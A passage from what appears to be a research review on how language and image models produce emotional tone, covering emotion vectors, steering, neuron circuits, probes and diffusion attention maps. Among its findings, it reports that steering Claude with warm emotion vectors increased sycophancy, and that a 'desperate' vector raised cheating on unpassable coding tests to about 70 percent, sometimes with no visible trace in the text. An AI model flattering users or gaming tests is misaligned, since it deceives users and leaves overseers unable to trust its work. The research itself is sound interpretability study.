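Here $\hat{v}_e$ is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, $r$ is the average length of residual stream vectors in that layer, and $s$ is the strength. At a strength of 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical residual stream vector. A negative strength reverses the added vector's direction.

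Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's replies to a user who believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed, suggested a test and acknowledged that the fear was real. Steered with "loving" at +0.1, Claude called the user's art "a profound gift of presence and love made visible" and ended with a yellow heart. With "loving" at −0.1, the reply kept the sceptical arguments but dropped the reassurance. With "calm" at −0.1, Claude swore and told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

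The vectors clearly affect the wording of replies, but they also affect the content. In the loving reply, the model stopped disagreeing with the user. Across a set of similar conversations, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them inappropriately. Subtracting these vectors made replies harsher. A developer who used such a vector to make a chatbot warmer could also make it less honest.

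An active emotion vector can change a model's behavior without showing in the tone of its text. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its text. When they subtracted the "calm" vector on the same task, it also cheated, but wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

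Like boosting attention, adding the "loving" vector shows that it can make a reply warmer, but doesn't show that it made a particular condolence warm. Subtracting a fixed amount of the vector comes closer to showing this, but may push the activation well below its normal level. Ablating the direction in unsteered replies, as Tigges and colleagues did with sentiment, would test more directly whether those replies rely on it.

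Evidence from other models is mostly consistent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by another team in which steering steadily shifted the emotional character of text from Llama and Qwen models. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the Anthropic study on Llama 3.1 8B, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded, including the one with changed numbers. But steering worked notably differently than in Claude, so its effects in one model may not predict those in another.

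### What post-training changed

Reading the colon also lets researchers study the effects of training, which no map of a prompt can show. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors there before and after Claude's post-training. They found a general shift from exuberant emotions towards gloomy and reflective ones, but much of the earlier pattern survived, with a correlation between the two versions of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The differences grew in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers reflect the planned reply.

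In one of the challenging prompts, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot listened. The earlier version answered, "I'm honored by your trust", before expressing concern. The finished model wrote that the user's isolation showed "warning signs I can't ignore". The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, but post-training had made "weary" and "gloomy" more active and "elated" less active.

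The warmth in this case seems to have existed before post-training, which changed what accompanied it from pleasure at the compliment to worry about the user. This suggests that a model might offer the dog's owner condolences even without post-training, though perhaps differently.

The researchers applied the same vectors to both versions, so the comparison depends on the vectors having kept their meaning. The earlier version also described itself as an AI assistant made by Anthropic, so its training text probably already included examples of such assistants. If so, the comparison understates how much the developer's choices contributed to the tone.

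### What emotion vectors leave open

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. If Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to those of the assistant when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting mood but found no sign of one. They trained a classifier to detect emotions that speakers felt but did not express. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content.

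A consistently warm reply may therefore come from the model repeatedly retrieving the same emotional information, perhaps through attention. A reading at the colon might explain "I'm so sorry" but not a kind remark five sentences later.

The vectors may also reflect accidental features of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues used the neutral dialogues to remove some confounds, but think others probably remain. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a model with no post-training, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The main dimension of the vectors again ran from negative to positive emotions. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

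This similarity is weaker support for the vectors than it might seem, because Hollowell found much of the same structure in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer has run. The embeddings for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. A sensible arrangement of emotions could therefore come largely from the vocabulary of the stories, so the dose and party experiments are better evidence that a model has processed a situation.

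Researchers often display emotion vectors by colouring each token according to its activation, which produces another heat map. Hollowell's results show that people shouldn't read these maps word by word either. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves, a figure Hollowell treats as a minimum estimate of confounding. Some of these peaks might instead be summaries like those that Tigges and colleagues found at commas, and readers can't tell which from a heat map alone. Even in documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. The colours made more sense over whole passages, where emotional text generally stood out from its surroundings.

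None of this is evidence that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble an emotional person's and depend on these internal representations, and they make no claim about subjective experience. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubts that even the functional label fits, because the vectors alter Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. This disagreement doesn't affect an explanation of tone, which needs only the effect on the output.

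### Three readings of the dog owner's message

The message "My dog died this morning. What do I do with his bed?", with the instruction "Be warm and brief", illustrates how much the tools' results can differ. The results below are invented for illustration. The first row uses the earlier leave-one-out scores of 0.20 for the instruction and 0.10 for the news.

| Tool | Invented result | What someone might conclude |
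|---|---|---|
| Prompt map from leave-one-out | "warm" is darker than "died" | The developer's instruction made the reply kind |
| Attention map of one late head, at the colon | 0.5 on the full stop after "morning", 0.1 on "died" | The model barely noticed the death |
| Emotion-vector reading | "sad" is high from "died" onwards, and "loving" rises at the colon | The death made the model sympathetic |

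All three results could be accurate. The instruction might matter slightly more than the news when both are present. The full stop might hold a summary of the whole first sentence, in which case the head did receive information about the death. The vectors at the colon might represent the emotion the reply is about to express.

Some evidence supports the conclusion in the last row. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors at the colon for a nearly identical message and eleven others with different emotional content. "Sad" was elevated for messages about loss, but "loving" was active for all twelve, including one from a user drinking tea and watching the rain. A high reading of "loving" after the dog's death is therefore weak evidence that the death caused it.

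To test whether sad news or an instruction to be warm better explains the "loving" vector's activity, a researcher could measure that activity with sad and neutral news, each with and without the instruction. If the activity stayed high without the sad news but fell without the instruction, the instruction would be the better explanation.

The full stop needs a different test. The researcher could run the model on the original message and on a version with a neutral verb that splits into the same number of tokens. They would then copy the value vectors at the full stop from the neutral run into the original run, keeping the attention weights frozen, and have raters rate the warmth of the replies. A clear loss of warmth would mean that the full stop had carried information about the bad news. If the warmth stayed the same, the head might have been using the full stop as an attention sink,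 or the information might also have reached the reply by another route.

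## Finding the model parts that produce emotional wording

Even if the full stop does hold the news of the dog's death, some heads and neurons would still have to turn that news into "I'm so sorry". Several teams have searched for such parts, but most studied how models recognise the emotion in a text, which a model can do without expressing that emotion.

### Recognition and expression

A model's internal representations can differ from what it writes. Zhang and Zhong trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to sort Reddit-style posts into six emotions and a neutral category. With Qwen3-0.6B, a probe on the last layer chose the right label 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent when they asked the model for the label. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods differed by less than two percentage points.

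Part of the gap may arise because the probes were trained on a large set of labelled posts, while the model had to answer without examples. But the small model evidently encoded emotional information that didn't reach its answer. So a good probe result is weak evidence of what a model will write, and even weaker evidence of the tone it will use.

### Building an emotion circuit

Wang and colleagues studied expression directly. GPT-4o mini generated their 480 event descriptions from 160 neutral scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The descriptions avoid emotion words, but the system prompt named an emotion, for example "Always reply in anger", so the six runs on each event differed only in that word. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and went as follows:

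1. For each event and layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token and subtracted its average over the six emotions, which cancels whatever the event contributes. Averaging the remainders over all events gave one emotion vector per emotion and layer.
2. To test the vectors, they removed the emotion instruction and steered the model with them in layers 11 to 20. On new events, 91.22 percent of the replies expressed the target emotion.
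3. They scored each MLP neuron by how far it pushed the residual stream along the emotion vector.
4. They switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much the residual stream's component along the vector fell.
5. They measured how strongly a push at each layer's attention or MLP step shifted the model's final emotional state. The more influential steps got more places in a circuit with an average of ten neurons or heads per step.
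6. Again without the instruction, they shifted the activity of these parts by the average amount that had set each emotion apart. This time 99.65 percent of replies expressed the target emotion.

The score in the third step is

$$c_j = g_j \,(w_j \cdot v_e)$$

where $g_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and $v_e$ is the emotion vector. A neuron with an activation of 3 whose vector has a component of 0.2 along "anger" contributes 0.6.

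The circuit's biggest advantage over steering was for surprise, where success rose from 67.71 to 100 percent. But the circuit hardly beat the one-line instruction, which worked 98.96 percent of the time on the same events. The result is interesting mainly because it links emotional expression to particular parts of the model.

### What the ablations measured

Wang and colleagues also switched off the highest-scoring neurons in every layer while the model followed the emotion instruction. Switching off two to four per layer produced most of the effect, and going up to 128 added little. Doing the same to a few attention heads per layer had a similarly large effect, but switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

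The researchers measured that effect on an internal emotion score, which is the residual stream's component along the emotion vector, summed over the layers. The study includes no ratings of the text after ablation, so it is unknown whether the replies sounded less angry. Some of the drop is also guaranteed, because the researchers picked the neurons for raising this component.

The same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gave a less tidy picture. The table shows how far the emotion score fell.

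| Removed from each layer | Anger | Happiness | Random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neurons | 171 | 260 | 0.4 |
| 128 neurons | 657 | 636 | 10 |
| 1 head | 119 | 79 | 129 |
| 8 heads | 544 | 434 | 323 |

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern in Qwen as the same as in Llama, but four neurons per layer had only about 26 percent of the effect of 128 neurons for anger and 41 percent for happiness. For five of the six emotions, removing one random head per layer had a larger effect than removing the top-ranked one. The chosen neurons clearly matter in Qwen, but the evidence for the chosen heads is weaker, at least when the experiment removes only a few.

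Control over the text was weaker too. Steering worked more than 92 percent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 percent for each of the four negative emotions. Using the circuit at double strength worked 66 percent of the time on average, with 100 percent for disgust and 18 percent for anger. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes negative emotions harder to elicit from Qwen. But Qwen produced angry text 96 percent of the time when the system prompt called for it, so the steering vector evidently lacks something that the instruction provides.

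### The instruction and the judge

In a plain-language summary of the work, Wang and colleagues attribute differences in activations solely to the emotion mechanism, because the input texts contain no emotion words. But the input also includes an instruction that names the emotion. Subtracting the average over all six emotions removes the effects that the six instructions share, such as a general tendency to follow instructions, but it can't remove the effects specific to being told to sound sad. Nobody has checked whether the model uses the same neurons when it offers condolences for a dog's death without being told to.

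The other weakness is the judge, GPT-4o mini, which received the target emotion and the reply and had to decide whether the style matched. It was sensibly instructed to judge tone rather than whether the content was good or bad news. But a yes-or-no question about a named emotion encourages a yes, and a disgusted reply could easily pass as an angry one. A stricter test would have the judge pick one of the six emotions without knowing the target. The percentages also don't measure whether a reply was sensible, and "Always reply in sadness" is a much cruder goal than tact.

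### What attention maps leave out

The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but many attention heads. The average overlap was 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention provides shared pathways for emotional context, while neurons are specific to each emotion.

If that is right, an attention map shows the part of the process that varies less with tone. The same heads might move information about the death to the end of the prompt whether the model then wrote "I'm so sorry" or "That vet should be ashamed". The neurons would determine which reply it wrote, so the two maps could look alike. Rana's forbidden-word experiment also suggested this.

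Findings on emotion recognition seem to conflict with those on generation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how models infer emotions from text. According to *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026), it found that attention had the dominant role in the middle layers. Both sets of findings could be true if attention collects the emotional information and MLPs contribute more to turning it into words.

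### Emotion without emotion words

For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 passages that convey emotion without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and the coffee cold. A man's photograph and a small urn are across from a woman's seat. The passages cover eight emotions, each in three subject areas; grief, for example, could follow a death, a ruined career or a break-up. Another 96 passages on the same subjects are neutral.

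Keeman tested whether the emotion circuits in earlier studies responded to emotional meaning or just to words like "devastated". The experiments used three open models, each with and without instruction training. In all six versions, probes separated emotional from neutral passages with an AUROC of 1.000, meaning every emotional passage scored higher than every neutral one. Naming the emotion was harder, and performance was 1 to 7 percent lower on passages without emotion words than on passages with them. The smallest models had the largest drops.

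Activation patching also separated the two abilities. When Keeman copied activations from a text with emotion words into a run on a vignette, the model got better at naming the vignette's emotion, whichever emotion the first text expressed. The patch seems to have carried information that emotion was present, but not which emotion it was.

This limits what maps that highlight emotional vocabulary can explain. The message "I laid the table for two again last night" may contain no words for such a map to highlight, yet the model can detect that it is emotional. If the message also contains "heartbroken", the map will look convincing, but the model might have detected the grief without that word. EmpDG's second encoder, which read only a list of emotional words, would have missed most of the content of Keeman's vignettes.

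A perfect score on one author's texts calls for some caution, because the writer may have habits that separate the emotional passages from the neutral ones. Keeman partly checked for this with neutral stories that matched the vignettes in sensory detail and sentence structure. The probe scored these stories at 0.04 and the emotional passages at 0.999. That rules out richness of detail as the explanation but not every quirk of style, so vignettes by several writers would be better. *Negative Before Positive* adds some independent evidence, since flipping an outcome from good to bad while keeping the topic fixed produced opposite responses inside several open models.

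Keeman's models had to label an emotion, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have answered the woman at the table kindly.

### From punctuation to emotion features

A probe shows that information is present, but not what form it takes. To find the form, Shu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as expressions of surprise.

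The team gave three open models 9,870 texts whose writers had named their own emotions. Each prompt ended with "the emotion implied is:", and they read the features at the final token. They describe three phases, in which features for syntax and formatting dominate the early layers, features for topics and situations come next, and emotion features appear last.

The order partly reflects the choice to measure at the final token. That token is a colon, so its position holds little besides punctuation until attention brings in information from the text. The order might be different at a word like "died".

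Late emotion features are also hard to reconcile with Keeman's probes, which detected emotional content in early layers. Shu and colleagues suggest that probes succeed before the last phase by picking up concepts that tend to accompany emotions, such as an urn. Keeman's use of three subject areas per emotion guards against dependence on a single topic, but a probe could still rely on a mixture of such concepts. "The model detects emotion" may then mean only that it detects the kinds of situations in which people have emotions, which is often enough to produce a kind reply.

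The researchers switched off one feature at a time and measured how much the score of the correct emotion label changed. They then traced back to the earlier features that fed the important ones. This identified 105 features in Gemma 2 2B. Anger, joy and fear had many features of their own. None was explicitly about disgust, which the model seemed to build from broader features such as negative sentiment. Rescaling the 105 features raised the model's F1 for disgust from 0.28 to 0.68.

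Wang's circuits, by contrast, produced disgust in every reply from both Llama and Qwen. The models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to predict how well a model expresses an emotion from how well it recognises one.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far average over many texts, whereas an attribution graph traces the computation for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output using sparse features. They then freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for that prompt. This makes the model behave linearly around that input, so its output can be split into contributions that run from the input tokens through the features to the score of an output token.

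In the dog owner example, such a graph might show "died" activating a feature for bereavement, which then raises the score of "sorry". That would be far more informative than highlighting a word. But the method freezes attention, so the graph can't show why a head attended to "died", and it normally explains only one output token.

Nobody seems to have published a graph of an emotional reply. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with graphs that target a probe's score instead of an output token. Its probes measured sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and reasoning in two small models. The paper also compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the next token.

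The two sets overlapped, but many features appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the internal score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time but left the score almost unchanged at 102. This makes sense for a sentence that quotes an insult from a harassment report, because the model has to represent the insult even though the most likely next word may be a neutral one such as "removed".

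Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating a word rely on separable mechanisms. Their evidence about word generation is weaker than it looks. Removing features that were chosen because they support the most likely token will probably change that token, and the replacement could be a synonym with the same tone. Removing the features common to both graphs also changed the next token in 38 percent of the toxicity prompts.

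The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seemed to detect that the text was a review. Even with a causal graph, someone has to check what the features respond to. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a feature that detects film reviews for one that detects sadness.

### Does steering reach states that no prompt can?

Much of the evidence about which parts of a model produce emotional wording comes from steering, which alters the model's internal activations and may create states that never occur in ordinary use. A model has a limited vocabulary and input length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces one internal state at a given token and layer. These states are scattered points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic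 assumptions about the model, a steered state has zero probability of landing exactly on one of these points. Even if someone designs a steering vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to reconstruct prompts from internal states in three small models. The method recovered the prompt from unsteered states but failed at the first token for steered ones. The nearest matching tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered reply. In another test, worked examples in the prompt led a model to behave much as steering did, yet its internal states moved further from the steered ones. They therefore reject the idea that steering is equivalent to learning from examples in a prompt. Both methods can produce an angry reply, but the model's internal states can differ.

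One answer is that requiring steered states to exactly match states that prompts produce is too strict. Changing an activation by a billionth would also produce a state that no prompt reaches, and nobody would expect the reply to change. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered states come to natural ones for later work, although the distances in their experiments were far from negligible.

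*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless from "pernicious" differences between the representations an intervention creates and those that natural inputs produce. A difference is harmless to a claim about behaviour if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, especially when that pathway produces the expected behaviour. Steering with "loving" could in principle make a reply sweeter through a pathway that the model doesn't use when it writes ordinary condolences.

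Like steering, activation patching can produce an unnatural state, even when it combines only parts of natural ones. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues reduced such departures without losing accuracy by adding a penalty for them when training an intervention on a 7-billion-parameter model. They call this a first step and did not test it on emotional text.

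The model's behaviour also counts against the objection. In Llama, both the instruction and the circuit produced the requested emotion almost every time, so prompts can produce that kind of output even if they never produce the same internal state. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* also reports that stronger steering along two emotional dimensions moved the generated text steadily further in one direction. Given this steady change, steering seems more likely to exaggerate something the model already does than to suddenly switch on a hidden pathway.

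### From a circuit to one reply

Like many of the prompt edits, Wang's circuit is good evidence of how to produce an emotional tone but much weaker evidence of why a model wrote a particular condolence. The emotion vectors are averages over hundreds of events, and the experiments that succeeded in controlling tone added activity that the model had not produced on its own.

Explaining the reply to the dog's owner would take a more modest intervention, similar to the test proposed for the full stop. A researcher could run the model on the original message, but set the circuit's neurons at the colon to their values from a run with neutral news, then have people rate the warmth of the replies. Each neuron would stay within its normal range, although the combination of values might be unusual. Repeating this with the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers would show how much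 any disturbance of that size reduces warmth.

If removing the circuit's neurons reduced warmth clearly more than removing other neurons did, the circuit helped to make these replies warm. If the warmth survived, other parts of the model might have taken over. Neither result would show which words in the message to highlight. To find those words, the researcher would also have to edit the message and see which edits changed both the neurons' activity and the warmth of the reply.

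## Evidence from image generators and vision-language models

Pictures have an emotional tone too. For image generators, software can colour the finished picture, rather than the prompt, to show where the model attended to a particular prompt word. Chatbots don't offer this kind of map. The maps are good at locating objects, but a picture's mood often isn't confined to one part of it.

### How a prompt word gets a map

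Most research on word maps concerns diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate that noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, write a noisy picture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\,w$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $w$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it and repeats, often for 30 or 50 steps. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt gives very different pictures with different seeds.

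The prompt influences each step through cross-attention. A text encoder turns every token into a vector, and each position in the unfinished picture has attention weights divided among these tokens. With the prompt "a lonely house at dusk", a position in the sky might have a weight of 0.5 on "dusk", 0.2 on "lonely" and 0.3 on everything else. The weights on "lonely" across all positions form that word's attention map.

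As in a language model, a word's vector can also hold information from the rest of the prompt. This probably explains a result in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which mapped the word "carrot" over pictures containing a carrot and an eggplant. The map fell on the carrot when the prompt contained "an orange carrot", but moved to the eggplant when it contained "a purple carrot". Similarly, the map for "house" might partly reflect "lonely".

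### Editing pictures through their maps

Hertz and colleagues noticed that in Imagen, a Google model, the pixels of a bear attended to the word "bear" and the early steps settled the picture's structure. They then recorded the attention maps from one picture and forced them onto a second, generated from an edited prompt with the same seed.

Copying the cross-attention maps from the original image preserved the cake's shape and the background when the prompt changed from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake". With the same seed but no copied maps, the cake had a completely different shape. These are selected examples, but they are causal evidence that cross-attention helps control layout.

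The maps also leave out the value vectors. In this experiment, the attention weights came from the lemon prompt and the value vectors from the pumpkin prompt, so two different cakes had the same maps. Someone could similarly generate "a cheerful house at dusk" with the maps from "a lonely house at dusk". If one picture looked happy and the other sad, their identical maps couldn't explain the difference.

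Layout and content aren't perfectly separated. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" but copied the attention maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. They also adjusted the amount of snow on a "snowy mountain" by multiplying a single word's map by a number between −2 and 2. Increasing the weight of "lonely" in the same way might make a house look lonelier, but as with boosted attention in language models, that wouldn't show what set the mood of the original picture.

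### DAAM and the reach of adjectives

A single picture involves many maps, since every head in every cross-attention layer produces one at each step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their method, DAAM, enlarges each map to the size of the picture and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x, y] = \sum_{\text{steps, layers, heads}} \tilde{F}_k[x, y]$$

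Here $\tilde{F}_k[x, y]$ is the enlarged map's value for word $k$ at one point in the picture. Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because gradients would have required a separate calculation for every pixel, and testing changes to the input was impractical because even small ones produced very different pictures.

*What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention* checked its maps against objects marked by hand in pictures from 200 prompts, half of them with randomly swapped nouns. The score was the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. On the ordinary prompts, DAAM scored 64.8 percent for common objects, compared with 20.4 percent for marking the whole picture and 84.0 percent for the best model trained to outline objects.

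The other check is more relevant to mood, which has no outline to compare with a map. People rated how well maps reflected words of all kinds, and adjectives scored close to "good". However, Tang and colleagues dropped a word if any of its three raters found it too abstract, which could easily have excluded "lonely". They also acknowledge that these ratings show plausibility.

Their findings about adjectives bear more directly on mood. On average, 78 percent of a noun's map lay inside its adjective's map, but only 62 percent of the adjective's map lay inside the noun's, so the adjectives' maps extended well beyond the things they described.

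Adjectives sometimes did affect the wider area their maps covered. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while holding all the attention maps fixed. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. Similarly, the ground was rugged under a "bumpy" ball and grew blades of grass under a "spiky" one. The broad map for "rusty" correctly showed that the word could affect the background, at least in these few examples. But the maps stayed the same while the shed changed, so they couldn't show what the effect would be.

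### Choosing among heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally, although heads differ. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) ranked the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by their relevance to each of 34 concepts. They then disrupted the heads one after another by multiplying their attention to the prompt's words by −2.

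A picture of a copper object lost its copper look by the time the 11 attention heads most relevant to materials had been disrupted. When the least relevant heads were disrupted first, the look lasted until 71 had been disrupted. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking attention map because it shows that some heads affect a particular quality of the picture more than others do.

The nine concepts in this test included colour, weather and image style, which can all affect mood, but mood itself was not among them. The full list of 34 includes facial expressions such as "sad" and "angry", but these don't cover the mood of a picture without faces, such as one of a lonely house. A researcher could add a concept with words such as "lonely", "ominous" and "cheerful", disrupt its heads in the same order and have people rate the pictures.

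The same group later used the rankings to draw cleaner maps. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), they averaged the maps from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals, and the overlap with animals in 100 pictures rose from 75.4 to 77.7 percent. The gain is small, but one of their examples shows that a single map can merge two meanings of a word. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects, the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both, while the animal heads picked out the rodent and the electronics heads picked out the device. "Lonely" might likewise affect the lighting through some heads and the empty space around the house through others, and a single map would not separate the two effects.

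### ConceptAttention and newer models

Newer generators such as Flux process the prompt and the picture in the same attention layers and update the vectors of both. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, describe a way to draw maps for these models:

1. The user lists some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a vector.
2. These concept vectors pass through the model's layers alongside the prompt and the picture. They can draw information from the picture and from one another, but neither the picture nor the prompt can draw on them.
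3. In each layer, the method compares the attention output at every patch of the picture with the attention output for every concept.
4. Softmax turns each patch's results into shares, which the method averages over several layers.

The researchers tested the maps on photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. The table shows the average overlap in percent.

| Method | One main object | Several kinds of object |
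|---|---|---|
| DAAM, on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary cross-attention, on Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention, on Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |

ConceptAttention is clearly the best of these methods at finding objects, but its design means it can't show what caused a picture. The model can't use the concept vectors when it generates an image, and the test pictures were photographs that Flux hadn't generated. *BiasMap* (2025) describes a technique that, even for older models, can produce a map for a word that was never in the prompt. Someone could therefore generate "a house at dusk", ask for a map of "lonely" and get a convincing one, although the word had no part in making the picture.

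The map also depends on which other concepts the user lists. If a patch scores 2 for "lonely" and 1 for "house" before softmax, "lonely" gets a share of 0.73. If the user adds "grey" and the patch scores 3 for it, the share for "lonely" falls to 0.24, even though the picture hasn't changed.

*Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses attention maps from early in generation to predict whether the finished picture will be good, since the map of a successfully drawn object quickly becomes compact. A scattered map may therefore be a warning sign for an object word like "cat", but it could be normal for an emotional word like "lonely".

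In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) built an interface that shows DAAM maps step by step, averaged over 16 seeds. In their examples, attention is broad at first and later steps mostly refine it. They warn that viewers may take the maps as proof of causes, and they described the maps to test users only as summaries of attention. Their prompts were about things like apples, tables and birds, so the study offers little evidence about when a mood appears.

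### What makes a picture sad

Work on generating emotional pictures suggests that sadness comes from several kinds of visual features, which would make a word map less useful for explaining mood.

Earlier systems tried to change a picture's emotion by adjusting its colours or style. *EmoGen* (Yang, Feng and Huang, 2024) reports that one such system conveyed the intended emotion only 29 percent of the time. The paper's own system chooses the content, using links it learned between eight emotions and the objects and scenes in a large collection of labelled pictures. In that collection, cemeteries often go with sadness and snowy mountains with awe, while trees appear with every emotion. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 76.25 percent of the system's pictures, compared with 70.77 percent for Stable Diffusion.

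Yang and colleagues also asked 14 people what emotion each picture conveyed and why. In 88.39 percent of the answers, people attributed the emotion mainly to the content. This is evidence that objects and scenes matter, but it probably overstates how much, because the system was designed to convey emotion through content and people may not notice how much a grey sky affects them. Yang and colleagues note that a white rose may evoke sadness and a red one amusement, so an object's effect can depend on its colour.

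Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoEmoGen*, gave colour a part of its own. They added small sets of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion. Each of the eight emotions has its own set, meant to learn content such as objects and scenes. Two further sets, one for positive emotions and one for negative, are meant to learn shared qualities such as brightness and colour. The researchers then removed one group at a time:

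| Version | Intended emotion recognised |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80.15% |
| Without the shared sets | 78.83% |
| Without the emotion-specific sets | 75.37% |

Content again seems to matter more, although colours became monotonous or unnatural without the shared sets. The comparison is only rough, because the shared sets may learn more than brightness and colour, and the emotion-specific sets could partly compensate when the shared ones are removed. The measure also requires a classifier to distinguish sadness from fear or anger, and dark colours might make a picture gloomier without helping the classifier do that.

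Both systems take an emotion category as input, so neither is a test of which word in an ordinary prompt created a mood. Yuan and colleagues leave to future work the question of how attention shifts towards emotional features during denoising.

### A lonely house at dusk

Suppose a model turns "a lonely house at dusk" into a picture that most people find sad, and the map for "lonely" covers the whole picture. This could mean that the word set the mood, as "rusty" influenced everything in the shed, or that it had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues found that articles and punctuation also have broad maps, probably because they have little meaning.

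If the DAAM map for "lonely" covers only the house, it still can't show where the sadness comes from, because DAAM's formula contains no measure of sadness. The word may have darkened the windows, or the model may have attended to it there and drawn much the same house as it would have without it. The sadness might also come from the dusk, or from an empty field that the model tends to put around any single house.

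Prompt edits can, if people rate the sadness of the pictures without seeing the prompts.

| Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| a lonely house at dusk | Original |
| a large house at dusk | Removes the loneliness |
| a lonely house at noon | Removes the dusk |
| a large house at noon | Removes both |
| a lonesome house at dusk | Control for "lonely" |
| a lonely house at twilight | Control for "dusk" |

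Each prompt should run with the same long list of random seeds, so that every comparison is between pictures that started from the same noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each group, and pictures from the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference within a pair is

$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds needed. But as the lemon cake example showed, changing one word can alter the whole composition even with a fixed seed, so the correlation may be close to zero, and a single pair of pictures can be badly misleading.

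The word "lonely" also changes the composition. To measure how much this change contributes to the sadness, a researcher could generate "a large house at dusk" twice from each seed, once freely and once with the attention maps from the "lonely" picture. Suppose the original pictures have an average sadness of 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the free versions 4.0 and the versions with copied maps 4.7. Replacing "lonely" lowers sadness by 1.5 points in total, but by only 0.8 when the maps, and so most of the layout, stay the same. The other 0.7 points depend on the layout, such as how small the house looks in its field.

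A further experiment would test whether the map shows where "lonely" affects the mood. Suppose the map covers only the house. At each step, the researcher could make positions on the house use the prompt with "lonely" and all other positions use the prompt with "large", then do the reverse. If the map is accurate about the mood, the first arrangement should keep most of the sadness and the second should lose it. The separation would be imperfect because other layers pass information between parts of the picture.

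### Emotional captions

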